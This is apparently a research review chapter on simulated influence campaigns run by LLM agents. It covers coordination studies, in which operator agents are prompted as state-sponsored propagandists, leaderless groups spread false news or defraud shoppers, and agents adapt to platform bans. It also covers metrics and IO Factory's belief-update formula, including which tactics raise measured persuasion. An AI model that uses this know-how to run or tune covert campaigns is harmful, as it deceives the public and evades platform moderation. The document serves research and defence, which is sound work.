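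Running time can rise faster than the population. On four A100 GPUs, one step of a Reddit experiment took 20 seconds with 100 agents, 50 seconds with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. With commercial models, every call also costs money. Liu and colleagues spent about $940 on three companies' models for experiments that mostly started with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps.

Larger populations may still be worth simulating. In the same Reddit experiment, Yang and colleagues showed agents false statements, some of which started with a dislike. The dislike made no visible difference to the comments with 100 agents, but disliked posts drew clearly more disagreement with 10,000. They conclude that agents follow the crowd more in larger groups. However, the number of posts grew along with the number of agents, so each post had about as many readers as before, while the averages covered a hundred times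 as many posts. More data alone can make a small effect visible, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agents behaved differently in a larger crowd.

Hybrid designs make fewer model calls by using ordinary code for some decisions. Buitrago López and colleagues use fixed rules, with probabilities based on each user's demographic traits, to decide when ordinary users read, like, share or reply. They call Gemini for those users only when a post or reply needs text. Researchers can then see and adjust activity rates, but a user's decision to share doesn't depend on a model's reading of the post. Even with fewer calls, the team settled on 1,000 agents as a compromise between complexity and running time.

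A designer can also let a language model run only some of the users, such as the operators and the most influential accounts, while a formula like the bounded-confidence rule updates everyone else's opinions. Rossetti and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter-like simulation that mixes language-model agents with classical ones. AgentTorch, which Yang and colleagues list among comparable systems, simulates 8.4 million agents by asking the model about types of people, such as an age group, instead of individuals. This takes far fewer model calls, but everyone of one type shares the same answer, and no individual can reply to the fake nurse in their own words.

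The simulations of 2026 fall at different points on this scale. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs OASIS with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and up to 100,000 ordinary users. The study of prosocial interventions uses GPT-4o-mini for its 15,000 agents, and Buitrago López and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for their 1,000. The simulated election in Storhampton combined Concordia, a software library for building agents, with a Mastodon server. The published runs of Y Social and MOSAIC used models from 2024 and early 2025. Designers can substitute newer models in both, but they must then measure the agents' posting and sharing rates again.

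## How agents with a shared goal coordinate a campaign

A campaign's accounts have to support one another without appearing connected. The designers of a simulated campaign can arrange this by writing a script, putting a manager in charge, or giving the operators a goal and letting them decide how to coordinate.

Suppose ten operators are promoting candidate A with the story about the hospital that will close. Under a script, all ten repost the fake nurse at eight every morning and add the same hashtag. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes traditional bot campaigns as following fixed rules of this kind, such as always sharing one account's posts. Scripts are cheap to run and predictable, but the repetition helps platforms find the accounts, and the accounts keep posting the same way when nobody responds.

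A manager is a separate program that follows the campaign's progress and sends the operators their next instructions. For example, if it detects that bus drivers reply to posts about waiting times, it might assign three accounts to that subject. IO Factory has such a manager. Olejnik and colleagues keep it off the public platform and allow it to issue only limited instructions. A manager can change the plan during a run, but a bad decision affects every operator at once.

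In a self-organised campaign, nobody assigns tasks. Each operator knows the goal, reads its own feed and chooses an action. If several operators see that the nurse's post is popular and decide to share it, they have coordinated without a plan. Researchers call a group pattern emergent when it arises from the members' separate choices and no instruction prescribes it, so whether coordination counts as emergent depends on what the instructions contained.

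### Ten operators and one hashtag

In the preprint *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much organisation agents with a shared goal need to coordinate a campaign. They put 10 operators and 40 simulated users on a platform modelled on X and ran the simulation for 50 steps. They based the simulated users on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users shared the campaign's political views and half opposed them. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, ran every account.

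The operators' prompt told them that they were state-sponsored and had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag, which only they knew at the start. In each step, an account received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from randomly chosen others. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Common goal.** Each operator knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
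- **Knowledge of teammates.** The prompt also listed the names of the other operators.
- **Collective deliberation.** In addition, the operators met in a private channel every five steps, read summaries of their recent results and proposed three recommendations each. A separate agent, the Orchestrator, counted how many operators had made each suggestion and sent the five most popular back to the group.

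The Orchestrator is a limited kind of manager. It never posts and adds no ideas of its own, but it gives every operator the same plan.

The preprint reports averages over three runs per condition:

| Measure | Common goal | Teammates known | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of ties among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of operators' re-shares aimed at fellow operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
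| Co-retweet similarity of operators | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Text similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by simulated users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Here an operator has a tie to another if it commented on or re-shared that operator's posts at least once. Each of the ten operators can have ties to nine others, so there are 90 possible ties. About 67 of these existed under the common goal and about 80 in each of the other two conditions.

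Co-retweet similarity measures how much two accounts re-share the same posts, with less weight on posts that many accounts share. Without that weighting, two operators who each re-shared ten posts and had three in common would score 0.3. Simulated users scored 0.11 in every condition. To measure text similarity, the researchers use a language model to convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists. The maximum score is 1, and pairs of posts by simulated users scored between 0.61 and 0.63.

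The simulated users also re-shared more when the campaigns were better organised. For every 100 operator posts, they made 75 re-shares under the common goal, 102 when operators knew their teammates and 119 with deliberation. They wrote 33 or 34 comments per 100 operator posts in all three conditions.

### Knowing teammates compared with deliberating

Orlando and colleagues' main finding is that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as regular strategy meetings. The density of ties among operators rose by 0.15 in both conditions, but the finding holds less well for what operators shared and how far it spread. Knowing teammates accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.07 rise in co-retweet similarity and about 60 percent of the extra re-shares from simulated users, and the strategy meetings accounted for the rest.

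Orlando and colleagues attribute the effect of knowing one's teammates to imitation. When an operator's post collects a few re-shares, the operator's teammates see the author's name and the rising count in the next step, take the post for a success, and share it or write something similar. The new re-shares raise the count further, which attracts more teammates. One operator explained a re-share by writing that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates". The researchers call this a light form of social learning and argue that it can replace an explicit plan.

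A pull towards the majority can produce agreement without a leader. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups of agents chose between options, with no information favouring one over another. Whether a group settled on one option depended on how strongly its members followed the majority, which varied with the model and group size. Above a critical size, which differed between models, groups failed to agree. These agents had no campaign to run, so the experiment supports the mechanism in general but does not show that it caused the operators' behaviour.

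The direct evidence for imitation is weaker because it comes from the operators' own explanations, and a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. A better test would be to hide the re-share counts, or the names of the accounts that had shared a post, and check whether coordination fell.

### How much the prompts had settled

In the second condition of *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026, the version presented at The Web Conference), the prompt gave operators their teammates' names and ordered them to coordinate actively with those accounts, adding that "coordination is not optional". The paper says that the conditions differed only in the information available to operators, but this one added both the names and an order to cooperate. The title and abstract also call the coordination emergent, although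 an operator that shares its teammates' posts after reading this prompt is following an instruction. Separating the effects of the names and the order would require one group with the names but no order, and another with the order but no names.

The comparison between the second and third conditions doesn't have this problem, because both groups received the same order. It supports the narrower claim that meetings add little to the number of ties once operators know their teammates and have orders to work with them.

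Coordination was also high before anyone knew their teammates. If operators had spread their re-shares evenly over the other 49 accounts, about 18 percent would have gone to fellow operators. Under the common goal, 82 percent did. The secret hashtag probably helped, since at the start only an operator could have written a post containing it. Operators could therefore recognise campaign posts without a list of teammates, and they had a reason to share them. The network was also small enough for operators to find one another easily. If 50 accounts each post about once per step, a feed of 100 posts can hold nearly everything written in the last two steps.

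Much of the similarity in the operators' texts also comes from their shared assignment. All ten operators wrote about the same candidate with the same hashtag, whereas the simulated users came from two opposing camps. A fairer comparison group would be ordinary supporters of the candidate who were not told to campaign.

The small number of runs is another weakness. With three runs in each condition, a standard rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other. Orlando and colleagues therefore report no significance tests for density. They report very low p-values for text and co-retweet similarity, but these come from comparing pairs of posts or pairs of operators. Three runs contain 135 pairs of operators, and operators in the same run influence one another, so the pairs are far from independent.

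For the conference version, Orlando and colleagues increased the number of runs to ten. Density was then 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 across the three conditions, compared with about 0.45 among simulated users, and co-retweet similarity was 0.27, 0.30 and 0.35. The jump in density between the first two conditions is several times the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Text similarity was 0.86, 0.87 and 0.91, so most of the increase came from deliberation. The audience results may still come from the original three runs. The conference version gives the same figures as the preprint for re-shares per post and hashtag use, including identical standard deviations for the hashtag, although it describes the hashtag figures as averages over ten runs.

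Reciprocity, the extent to which operators returned one another's attention, is harder to interpret. The preprint reports 0.56 for the first condition and 0.68 for the second. Yet if 80 of 90 possible ties exist, at least 35 of the 45 pairs of operators must have ties in both directions. At least 70 of the 80 ties are then mutual, which gives a reciprocity of at least 0.875 on the usual definition. The published values must use a different definition, so density is the safer measure.

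### What the simulated audience did

The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42 percent under the common goal to 47 percent with known teammates and 54 percent with deliberation. These percentages cover the whole network, including the operators, whose job was to use the hashtag. The standard deviation under the common goal was 19 percentage points, larger than the total increase of 12 points.

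Simulated users who already sympathised with the campaign adopted the hashtag sooner and more often than its opponents. A user counted as an adopter after writing or re-sharing a post with the hashtag. Sympathisers often adopted it by re-sharing an operator's post the first time they interacted with an operator, so the counts of adoption and re-sharing partly overlap. Orlando and colleagues note that adopting the hashtag need not mean agreeing with the campaign, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinion of the candidate changed.

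With better coordination, operators got more re-shares, but their audience stayed about as concentrated as before. The researchers calculated a diversity score for each operator, which is higher when interactions come evenly from many users and lower when a few users account for most of them. The score averaged 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613 in the three conditions, with no significant differences.

The average chain of re-shares and comments that began with an operator's post grew from 3.84 to 4.56 posts. The operators may have caused part of this growth themselves, because the chains include their re-shares and comments as well as those of simulated users.

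### Copying versus dividing the work

Most of these measures record operators doing the same thing or supporting one another. A campaign could also coordinate by dividing the work, with one account sharing personal stories, another answering critics and a third courting journalists. During deliberation, one operator proposed a similar approach in which members would rotate, with each emphasising a different part of the message. Yet the operators' posts were most alike in the deliberation condition.

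Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested emergent coordination more strictly, using a much simpler task. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of the group, and learned after each round only whether their total was too high or too low.

Agents in this game fail if they all copy one another. Suppose the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 25, for a total of 250. If everyone responds to "too low" by adding 10, the total rises to 350, and if everyone then subtracts 10, it returns to 250. The group succeeds if five agents add 10 while the other five keep guessing 25. The agents must therefore develop different roles, although nobody assigns them.

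Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: instructions alone, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus a request to think about what other agents might do. He measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. On average, the guesses had predictive value only in the third condition, where agents also differed most consistently from one another. As in Orlando and colleagues' study, a short addition to a prompt changed how the whole group behaved.

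However, the groups in the third condition did not solve the task significantly more often. Across groups, overlap between agents and complementary behaviour predicted success only in combination. If the same holds for influence campaigns, measures of similarity and mutual support capture only one of the two parts of effective coordination. This is uncertain, because repetition can help a hashtag spread but doesn't help in the same way in a guessing game.

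### A hundred operators

Ten operators can have at most 90 ties among themselves, and most of these already existed in the weakest condition. To allow coordination to increase further, Orlando and colleagues also simulated 500 agents, 100 of them operators, for 300 steps. Each agent had a 4 percent chance of acting in each step, or about 12 actions over the run.

An average operator interacted with about 2.8 of its 99 fellow operators under the common goal (density 0.028), 4.4 with known teammates (0.044) and 4.8 with deliberation (0.048). Knowing teammates raised density by 57 percent, compared with 20 percent in the small network. Co-retweet similarity rose from 0.28 under the common goal to 0.32 with known teammates and 0.40 with deliberation, so deliberation again affected what operators shared more than how many teammates they contacted.

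The conditions therefore rank in the same order at a larger scale on these measures. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers describe a single large simulation and report no variation between runs. Operators also still made up a fifth of all accounts, a larger share than in real campaigns.

The choice of model also matters. When the team tried smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the agents often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the conversation.

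### Whether the threat is "already technically possible"

In Ballon's article for the University of Southern California, Luceri says the threat shown in the study is "already technically possible". He adds that simple agents can coordinate and push shared narratives without human control, and that campaigns could soon become fully automated and much harder to detect.

The first part is reasonable if it refers only to coordination. Nobody told an operator which post to share or what to write, and the group still concentrated its efforts. But people had chosen the candidate and hashtag, created the accounts, and in two of the three conditions named the team and ordered it to cooperate. The platform had no moderators and suspended no accounts. Outside a simulation, agents would also have to open accounts, keep them from being suspended and attract human followers.

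The experiment did not test whether such campaigns are harder to detect. The results give some reason to doubt that they are. When operators knew who their teammates were, they aimed 96 percent of their re-shares at one another, a conspicuous pattern. In the same article, the researchers recommend that platforms look for such joint behaviour.

Luceri cautions in Ballon's article that his study was only a simulation. The officials' accounts of the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns, reported in The Indian Express, are better evidence that agents can operate on real platforms, but neither those accounts nor the simulation shows that agents persuade people.

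### Groups with and without a leader

Orlando and colleagues did not include a manager who gives orders, but Qibing Ren and colleagues compared groups with and without one in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. They used the OASIS platform with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, and repeated each experiment ten times. Agents had an average 2 percent chance of acting in each step, so about 18 ordinary agents and two malicious ones were active at once.

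In the centralised groups, a leader reviewed the campaign's progress, chose tasks such as boosting a neglected topic, and sent them to the active members. In the decentralised groups, each agent could recognise posts that its partners had written or reacted to, and decided for itself whether to support them. The researchers tried both arrangements with agents that spread false news and with agents that acted as dishonest buyers and sellers in an online shop.

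The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Their false posts drew more likes, re-shares and agreeing comments from ordinary agents, and their shops sold more and earned higher profits. The researchers counted only ordinary agents' reactions, so members of a group could not raise its score by reacting to each other's posts. The false-news result was similar when they replaced the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama 3.1 8B.

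Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since agents without a leader tried more approaches, while those with a leader began to behave alike. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate variety as the cause. The leader was also a small language model, and a poor plan from it would have misdirected the whole group. A more capable leader might have reversed the result.

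Agents in the leaderless groups still shared information. They saw a record of the group's progress and read one another's reflections, short notes on what had worked. When the researchers removed the partners' notes, the groups became less effective. This is some experimental evidence that agents coordinate through imitation, although they copied written lessons as well as visible behaviour. The groups also adapted after the platform labelled their posts or banned some of their members.

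Part of a group's advantage may come from its size. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of initial posts constant and varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100. Ordinary agents reacted more as the group grew, though each additional agent eventually helped less. Many accounts that rarely acted did better than one very active account. Comparing a coordinated group with a lone operator therefore exaggerates the value of coordination, unless researchers also test an equally large group whose members ignore one another.

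The two studies reach different conclusions about whether uniformity hurts a campaign. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the groups with the most similar posts received the most re-shares from simulated users, while Ren and colleagues attribute the weaker results of groups with a leader to their members behaving alike. Differences between the feeds may explain some of this disagreement. OASIS recommends posts that match a user's interests, so a group that writes about many subjects can reach different people. The feed in Orlando and colleagues' platform doesn't select posts by subject, so a group loses no reach by repeating one message.

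## How the success of a simulated campaign is measured

Re-shares, hashtags and comments show how far a campaign spread, but not whether any simulated user changed their mind. Reports on influence operations often use one word, such as "impact", for both. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks for assessing disinformation and finds that they use different terms for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness". It helps to separate output, reach, engagement, adoption and change of belief, because a campaign can do well on one and badly on another.

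### From posts to beliefs

Output is the number of posts and comments the operators publish. A simulator's log gives the exact figure, but output measures only effort. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a guide for investigators of real campaigns, describes a 2017 Polish operation that produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and dropped back to zero within a couple of hours.

Reach is the number of users who see the campaign's content at least once. Exposures are the total number of times users see it, so a user who sees ten posts adds one to reach and ten to exposures. For real campaigns, researchers often have only an upper limit on reach. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, but as Nimmo points out, the figure does not show how often any of them saw one. A simulator can record every feed, but its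 designer must still decide what counts as an exposure, because one post in a prompt that contains a hundred may have no effect on what the model writes.

Engagement covers likes, comments and shares, which operators can produce themselves. Nimmo cites Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, whose posts drew reactions only from other accounts in the network. In a simulation, researchers can exclude such reactions and count only those of ordinary users, as Ren and colleagues did. But a simple count still doesn't distinguish angry replies from supportive ones, and it leaves out everyone who read the post without reacting.

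Adoption means that users repeat the campaign's slogan or story, as some did with the hashtag in the 50-agent study by Orlando and colleagues. A story is harder to search for than a hashtag because it can be told in many ways. Usman and Williamson (2026) report in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* that a keyword search found no simulated users repeating a false claim, although their posts contained close paraphrases of it. An automated comparison of the texts' meanings could not distinguish users who endorsed the claim from users who rebutted it.

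Most political influence operations aim to change beliefs, which are hard to observe. Investigators seldom know what the audience thought beforehand, and many other events affect its opinions during a campaign. Nimmo considers direct measurement impractical while an operation is running and ranks operations by how far their content travels. His six-category scale starts with content that stays in one community on one platform, rises through other communities and platforms to mainstream media and celebrities, and ends with a policy response or a call for violence. A campaign simulated on a single platform without journalists or politicians could hardly get past the second category.

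The scale is also better suited to campaigns that seek a mass audience than to those that work quietly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in April 2025. Anthropic concluded that such operations also need measures based on relationships and integration into communities.

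SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It treats platform statistics as intermediate variables, useful only if they help estimate how people's behaviour differed from what it would probably have been without the campaign. In a simulation, researchers can make this comparison by also doing a run without the campaign, but they must first find a way to measure what the agents believe.

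### Three ways to read an agent's belief

The simplest method is to ask the agents what they believe. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) builds each run around one proposition and records every agent's belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every round. The answers are easy to compare, but asking can influence the agent. If its answer of 0.7 enters its memory, it may repeat that number in the next round to stay consistent. Researchers can avoid this by asking the question separately and keeping the answer out of the agent's memory.

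Another method is to have a second model score what the agents write. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) let 30 agents express their opinions in plain language. After the run, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each text from −1 for full rejection of a claim to +1 for full acceptance. The agents never saw the scores. When Nasim and Fay assigned starting attitudes, the scores correlated with them at 0.97. A larger model from the same family rescored 320 opinions and mostly agreed (0.93). Nobody compared the scores with human judgements, and related models may make the same mistakes.

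How well model judges agree depends on the task. For 200 texts in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another about as well as three human annotators did, with an average correlation of 0.79 for the models and 0.77 for the humans. In an exploratory test by Usman and Williamson, two model judges gave the same label only 43.6 percent of the time. They also disagreed about which way the treatment had moved opinion, so the choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion.

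Even a perfect judge of agents' public statements could miss what they privately believe. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a social norm, told them that they wanted to fit in, and hinted that others approved of the norm. In the group discussion, 64 to 94 percent of the objectors, depending on the model, made neutral or supportive statements. Without the instruction and the hint, 52 to 92 percent still did. In a campaign study, such agents could look persuaded when they were only being polite. However, YS asked for their private views only before the discussion, so some may have changed their minds. To tell persuasion from politeness, researchers need to ask agents for their private views again at the end.

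Researchers can also store each belief as a number outside the language model and update it by formula. As in older opinion models, every change then has a known cause, but the researcher's assumptions about persuasion can affect the findings. Nasim and Fay let two opposing campaigns spend equal budgets early, late or throughout a run, and tested these schedules on both language-model agents and a population that followed a bounded-confidence rule. Under the rule, both campaigns did best by spending late. Among the language-model agents, one side gained by avoiding its opponent's schedule and the other usually gained by matching it, so no pair of schedules was stable. This instability appeared in 81 percent of resamples of the data.

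### How IO Factory follows a campaign

IO Factory combines a model judge with a formula. Olejnik and colleagues designed it so that they could trace every change in a simulated user's belief to a particular exposure. The system has three parts, which they call planes:

- the control plane starts the run, schedules the agents and moves the campaign from one phase to the next;
- the simulation plane contains the OASIS platform, the accounts and the rules of the campaign;
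- the evaluation plane records exposures, calculates changes of belief and compares runs.

The simulation keeps the platform, the campaign and the measurement separate, so researchers can change either the feed or the campaign while holding the other fixed. A post can affect a user's beliefs only after the user has encountered it and the software has recorded the exposure.

The campaign passes through ten phases:

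| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operators study the population and its network |
| Narrative design | The manager and operators draft messages |
| Infrastructure | Operators establish their accounts through ordinary activity |
| Content production | Operators publish the first campaign posts |
| Laundering | Operators relay or cite existing campaign posts |
| Integration | Operators join conversations that users can see |
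| Amplification | Operators reply, share and widen the campaign's reach |
| Absorption | Operators step back while users continue to meet the material |
| Adaptation | The manager reviews progress and may return to an earlier phase |
| Evaluation | Operators stop publishing and the software summarises the results |

Each phase except the last has a minimum length, and most also have a condition for moving on, such as a certain amount of published content. The phases let researchers see when beliefs changed, which comparing only the start and finish would not show.

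The manager has more information than the organisers of a real campaign would. Its progress reports include changes in the users' measured beliefs, and the reconnaissance phase produces a summary of how susceptible the population is. Real operators have to infer this from likes and replies. Nasim and Fay gave their campaign agents a few of the population's written opinions but no belief scores, which is closer to what an operator could see.

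### From exposure to belief

Olejnik and colleagues call the beliefs they measure constructs. Each construct has a written definition and a scale from 0 to 10. For trust in public institutions, 10 means believing that institutions are competent, legitimate and fair, and 0 means believing that they are corrupt, incompetent or abusive.

Suppose an operator publishes a post about officials hiding a hospital's debts. When a user encounters it in a feed or search result and the encounter meets the measurement criteria, the software records an exposure. A model judge then rates the post's relevance to the construct, its stance and its persuasiveness, and gives its confidence in the reading. If the post is irrelevant or too weak, the user's value stays the same. Otherwise a formula gives the change:

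Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the change in one user's value for one construct after one exposure;
- p is the persuasiveness of the content, as rated by the judge;
- τ is the user's trust in the source;
- u is an update weight for the individual user;
- r is a repetition weight, which can reduce the effect of content the user has met before;
- λ is the update rate for the construct;
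- d is the direction of the content, +1 towards the top of the scale or −1 towards the bottom;
- γ is the judge's confidence in its reading.

The software adds Δ to the old value and keeps the result between 0 and 10:

x_new = min(10, max(0, x_old + Δ))

In an invented example, a bus driver has a value of 5 on a construct that measures support for candidate A. He sees a supportive post with a persuasiveness of 0.6 from an account he trusts at 0.5. His update weight and the repetition weight are both 1, the update rate is 0.1, the direction is +1 and the judge's confidence is 0.9.

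Δ = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.027

His support rises to 5.027. If he meets the same post again, the repetition weight becomes

r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ)

where n is the number of times the software has already processed his exposure to that post, ρ is a decay factor, and ρ_min is the lowest permitted weight. With ρ = 0.5 and ρ_min = 0.1, the second exposure adds 0.0135. By the fifth, ρⁿ has fallen to 0.0625, so the minimum of 0.1 applies and the exposure adds 0.0027. Five exposures to this post add about 0.053 in total.

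The repetition weight applies to each post separately. If five operators make the same argument in five different posts, and the other values stay the same, the driver moves by 5 × 0.027 = 0.135. Under these settings, the formula has a built-in bias towards campaigns that keep rewording their message.

### Comparing a run with its baseline

To measure a campaign's success, Olejnik and colleagues compare each active run with a matched baseline, which has the same population, platform, judge and formula but no operators or manager. They calculate the directional lift for each pair of runs:

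L = q × [(A_end − A_start) − (B_end − B_start)]

A is the average value of the construct among ordinary users in the active run, and B is the same average in the baseline. The sign q is +1 if the campaign's goal is to raise the value and −1 if it is to lower it, so a positive lift means movement in the campaign's intended direction.

Suppose average support for candidate A rises from 5.00 to 5.40 in the active run and from 5.00 to 5.25 in the baseline. The lift is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Without the baseline, researchers would credit the campaign with the full 0.40. If a campaign aims to reduce trust, researchers multiply the difference by −1. For example, if trust falls from 6.00 to 5.50 in the active run and from 6.00 to 5.90 in the baseline, the lift is −1 × (−0.50 + 0.10) = 0.40.

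A baseline run without a campaign matters because opinions in simulated populations drift on their own. Nasim and Fay tested eight claims without any campaign, giving the population the same starting attitudes for each. On their scale from −1 to +1, average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. When opposing campaigns competed over the autism claim, drift accounted for about two fifths of the change in average opinion.

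A baseline does not show whether the operators followed their instructions, so researchers have to check what operators wrote before interpreting a low or negative lift. The agent assigned to argue that the vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97 percent of its messages. Anyone who looked only at the assigned roles would conclude that this campaign had failed to persuade, when it had hardly taken place. The agent assigned to dispute that vaccination reduces child mortality supported vaccination in 58 percent of its messages.

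### What IO Factory found

Olejnik and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, a single campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In the other, the campaign tried to lower trust in public institutions. Each experiment had 13 matched replicates, each pairing an active run with its baseline. Every run had 10,000 simulated users, and the active runs added 1,000 operators.

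| | Eating insects | Trust in Russia | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's aim | Raise support | Raise trust | Lower trust |
| Directional lift | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.336 |
| Processed exposures per run | About 495,000 | About 495,000 | About 597,000 |
| Exposures that changed a value | 29.3% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Users' posts on the topic at the end | 1.0% | 2.9% | 42.6% |

All three beliefs moved in the intended direction, but the changes were small on a scale of 0 to 10. A lift of 0.132 is about what five first-time exposures would produce in the bus driver example, while users in that experiment each processed about 50 exposures per construct.

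Reach was about 0.49 in both experiments, so roughly half of the simulated users had a recorded interaction involving an operator. The lift for public institutions was about two and a half times as large as the others, even though the campaigns were equally successful when judged by reach alone. Adoption would also have been misleading, because users wrote almost three times as many posts about Russia as about eating insects, but the two lifts were nearly the same.

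The high share of posts about public institutions is hard to interpret because the baseline runs did not record topics. Public institutions are a common subject, and simulated users might have written about them often even without a campaign. The larger lift also doesn't show that destroying trust is easier than building it. The two experiments differed in the number of constructs, the content and the direction, so Olejnik and colleagues interpret them separately. In the experiment on institutions, the formula changed a value after 90.4 percent of exposures, about three times the rate in the other experiment.

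In the experiment with two constructs, most movement occurred during the content production phase, when campaign posts first appeared. Trust in institutions moved most during the amplification phase. These timings could help defenders decide when to intervene in a simulation, though they might change with a different feed or formula.

Olejnik and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 users plus 10,000 operators, which tested only whether the software could work at that size. Their evidence about lift comes from the smaller experiments. They describe all their findings as simulator results under declared assumptions that "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness".

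### What a positive lift means

Under the formula, persuasive content from a trusted source changes beliefs. A persuasive message cannot backfire, and its effect does not depend on whether the user already agrees, except at the ends of the scale. The formula has no term for forgetting, so a gain lasts until other content reverses it. Olejnik and colleagues list content "in the wrong direction" among exposures that may leave a value unchanged. If arguments against the campaign have no effect in the software, other users cannot talk anyone out of a belief.

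With these rules, a positive lift is almost guaranteed once operators publish relevant messages and users encounter them. The size of the lift depends on the settings. Doubling λ doubles the effect of each exposure, except when a value reaches 0 or 10, and no human data determine what λ should be. IO Factory is more useful for comparing campaigns under identical settings than for estimating how strong one campaign is.

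The persuasiveness rating p adds uncertainty because people disagree about what is persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who compared the same arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, when chance would give about 50. A model judge agreed with the majority in 72 percent of cases. Such a judge may predict average preferences fairly well, but IO Factory applies its model's rating to individuals, who differ. That model, Gemma 4 31B, also writes the messages it rates, and it may rate its own style more highly. Nasim and Fay avoided one form of this problem by using different model families for the population and the judge.

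Human data would still be needed if the model's own revisions replaced the formula, because *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found systematic differences between people and the six models it tested.

All three lifts are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests. The test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the active and baseline labels within each pair were interchangeable. With 13 pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8,192, or about 0.0002. The reported values therefore mean the active run moved further in the campaign's direction than its baseline in all or nearly all pairs. This is good evidence that the simulator behaves consistently.

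A statistically significant result in a simulation is not evidence about people, however many runs it is based on. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues object to p-values in simulations because researchers can make a tiny difference significant by running the model often enough, and because they already know that two differently programmed conditions will differ. The second objection applies well to IO Factory, because its formula turns persuasive exposure into movement. White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter. That is not yet possible here, because nobody has linked a change of 0.132 to a survey answer or a vote.

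Repeated runs show how much chance affects the result. Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, advise starting with at least 30 runs and continuing until the variation in the outcome settles. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* used 30 runs for its simulated forum. IO Factory's 13 pairs seem enough to establish the direction of the lifts, but more would give a better estimate of their size.

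### What a placebo campaign would add

IO Factory's baseline has no operators. The active run adds 1,000 accounts, more posts, more discussion of the target subject, a persuasive message and a manager, so the lift combines the effects of all of these. A placebo campaign would keep the operators but remove the feature that researchers want to test.

For example, 1,000 operators could post about football as often as the real operators post about public institutions. The judge would rate their posts irrelevant, but the posts would still push other users' opinions about institutions out of users' feeds. Researchers could then see how much of the lift came from crowding the feed. In another version, the operators would argue equally for and against institutions. This would show whether drawing attention to the subject moves beliefs even when the messages have no overall direction. Researchers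 could also test the value of coordination by removing only the manager and any information about teammates.

The software seems able to support part of this. The description of the ten phases mentions a "silent-control run" that skips narrative design and content production, but Olejnik and colleagues report no results from one.

Across 112 matched pairs of runs, Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage for several accounts over one when both delivered the same amount of campaign material. Each run had 12 ordinary agents, who received the material from either one account or four. After the opening round, each agent saw one campaign post and four ordinary posts in each of five rounds, for a total of 60 campaign exposures per run. Among the four smaller models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one on a scale from −3 to +3 (95 percent interval −0.009 to 0.125).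 Among three larger models, the difference was −0.040 points (interval −0.113 to 0.035).

Usman and Williamson's test was small and left out much of what coordination can do, such as reaching new groups or supporting a story from several sides in one conversation. But their result suggests that an apparent benefit of having many accounts may come only from the extra exposures a larger campaign produces. In IO Factory, the operators increase both exposure and coordination, so the published lifts cannot separate the two effects.

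## Which tactics and network conditions make a campaign spread

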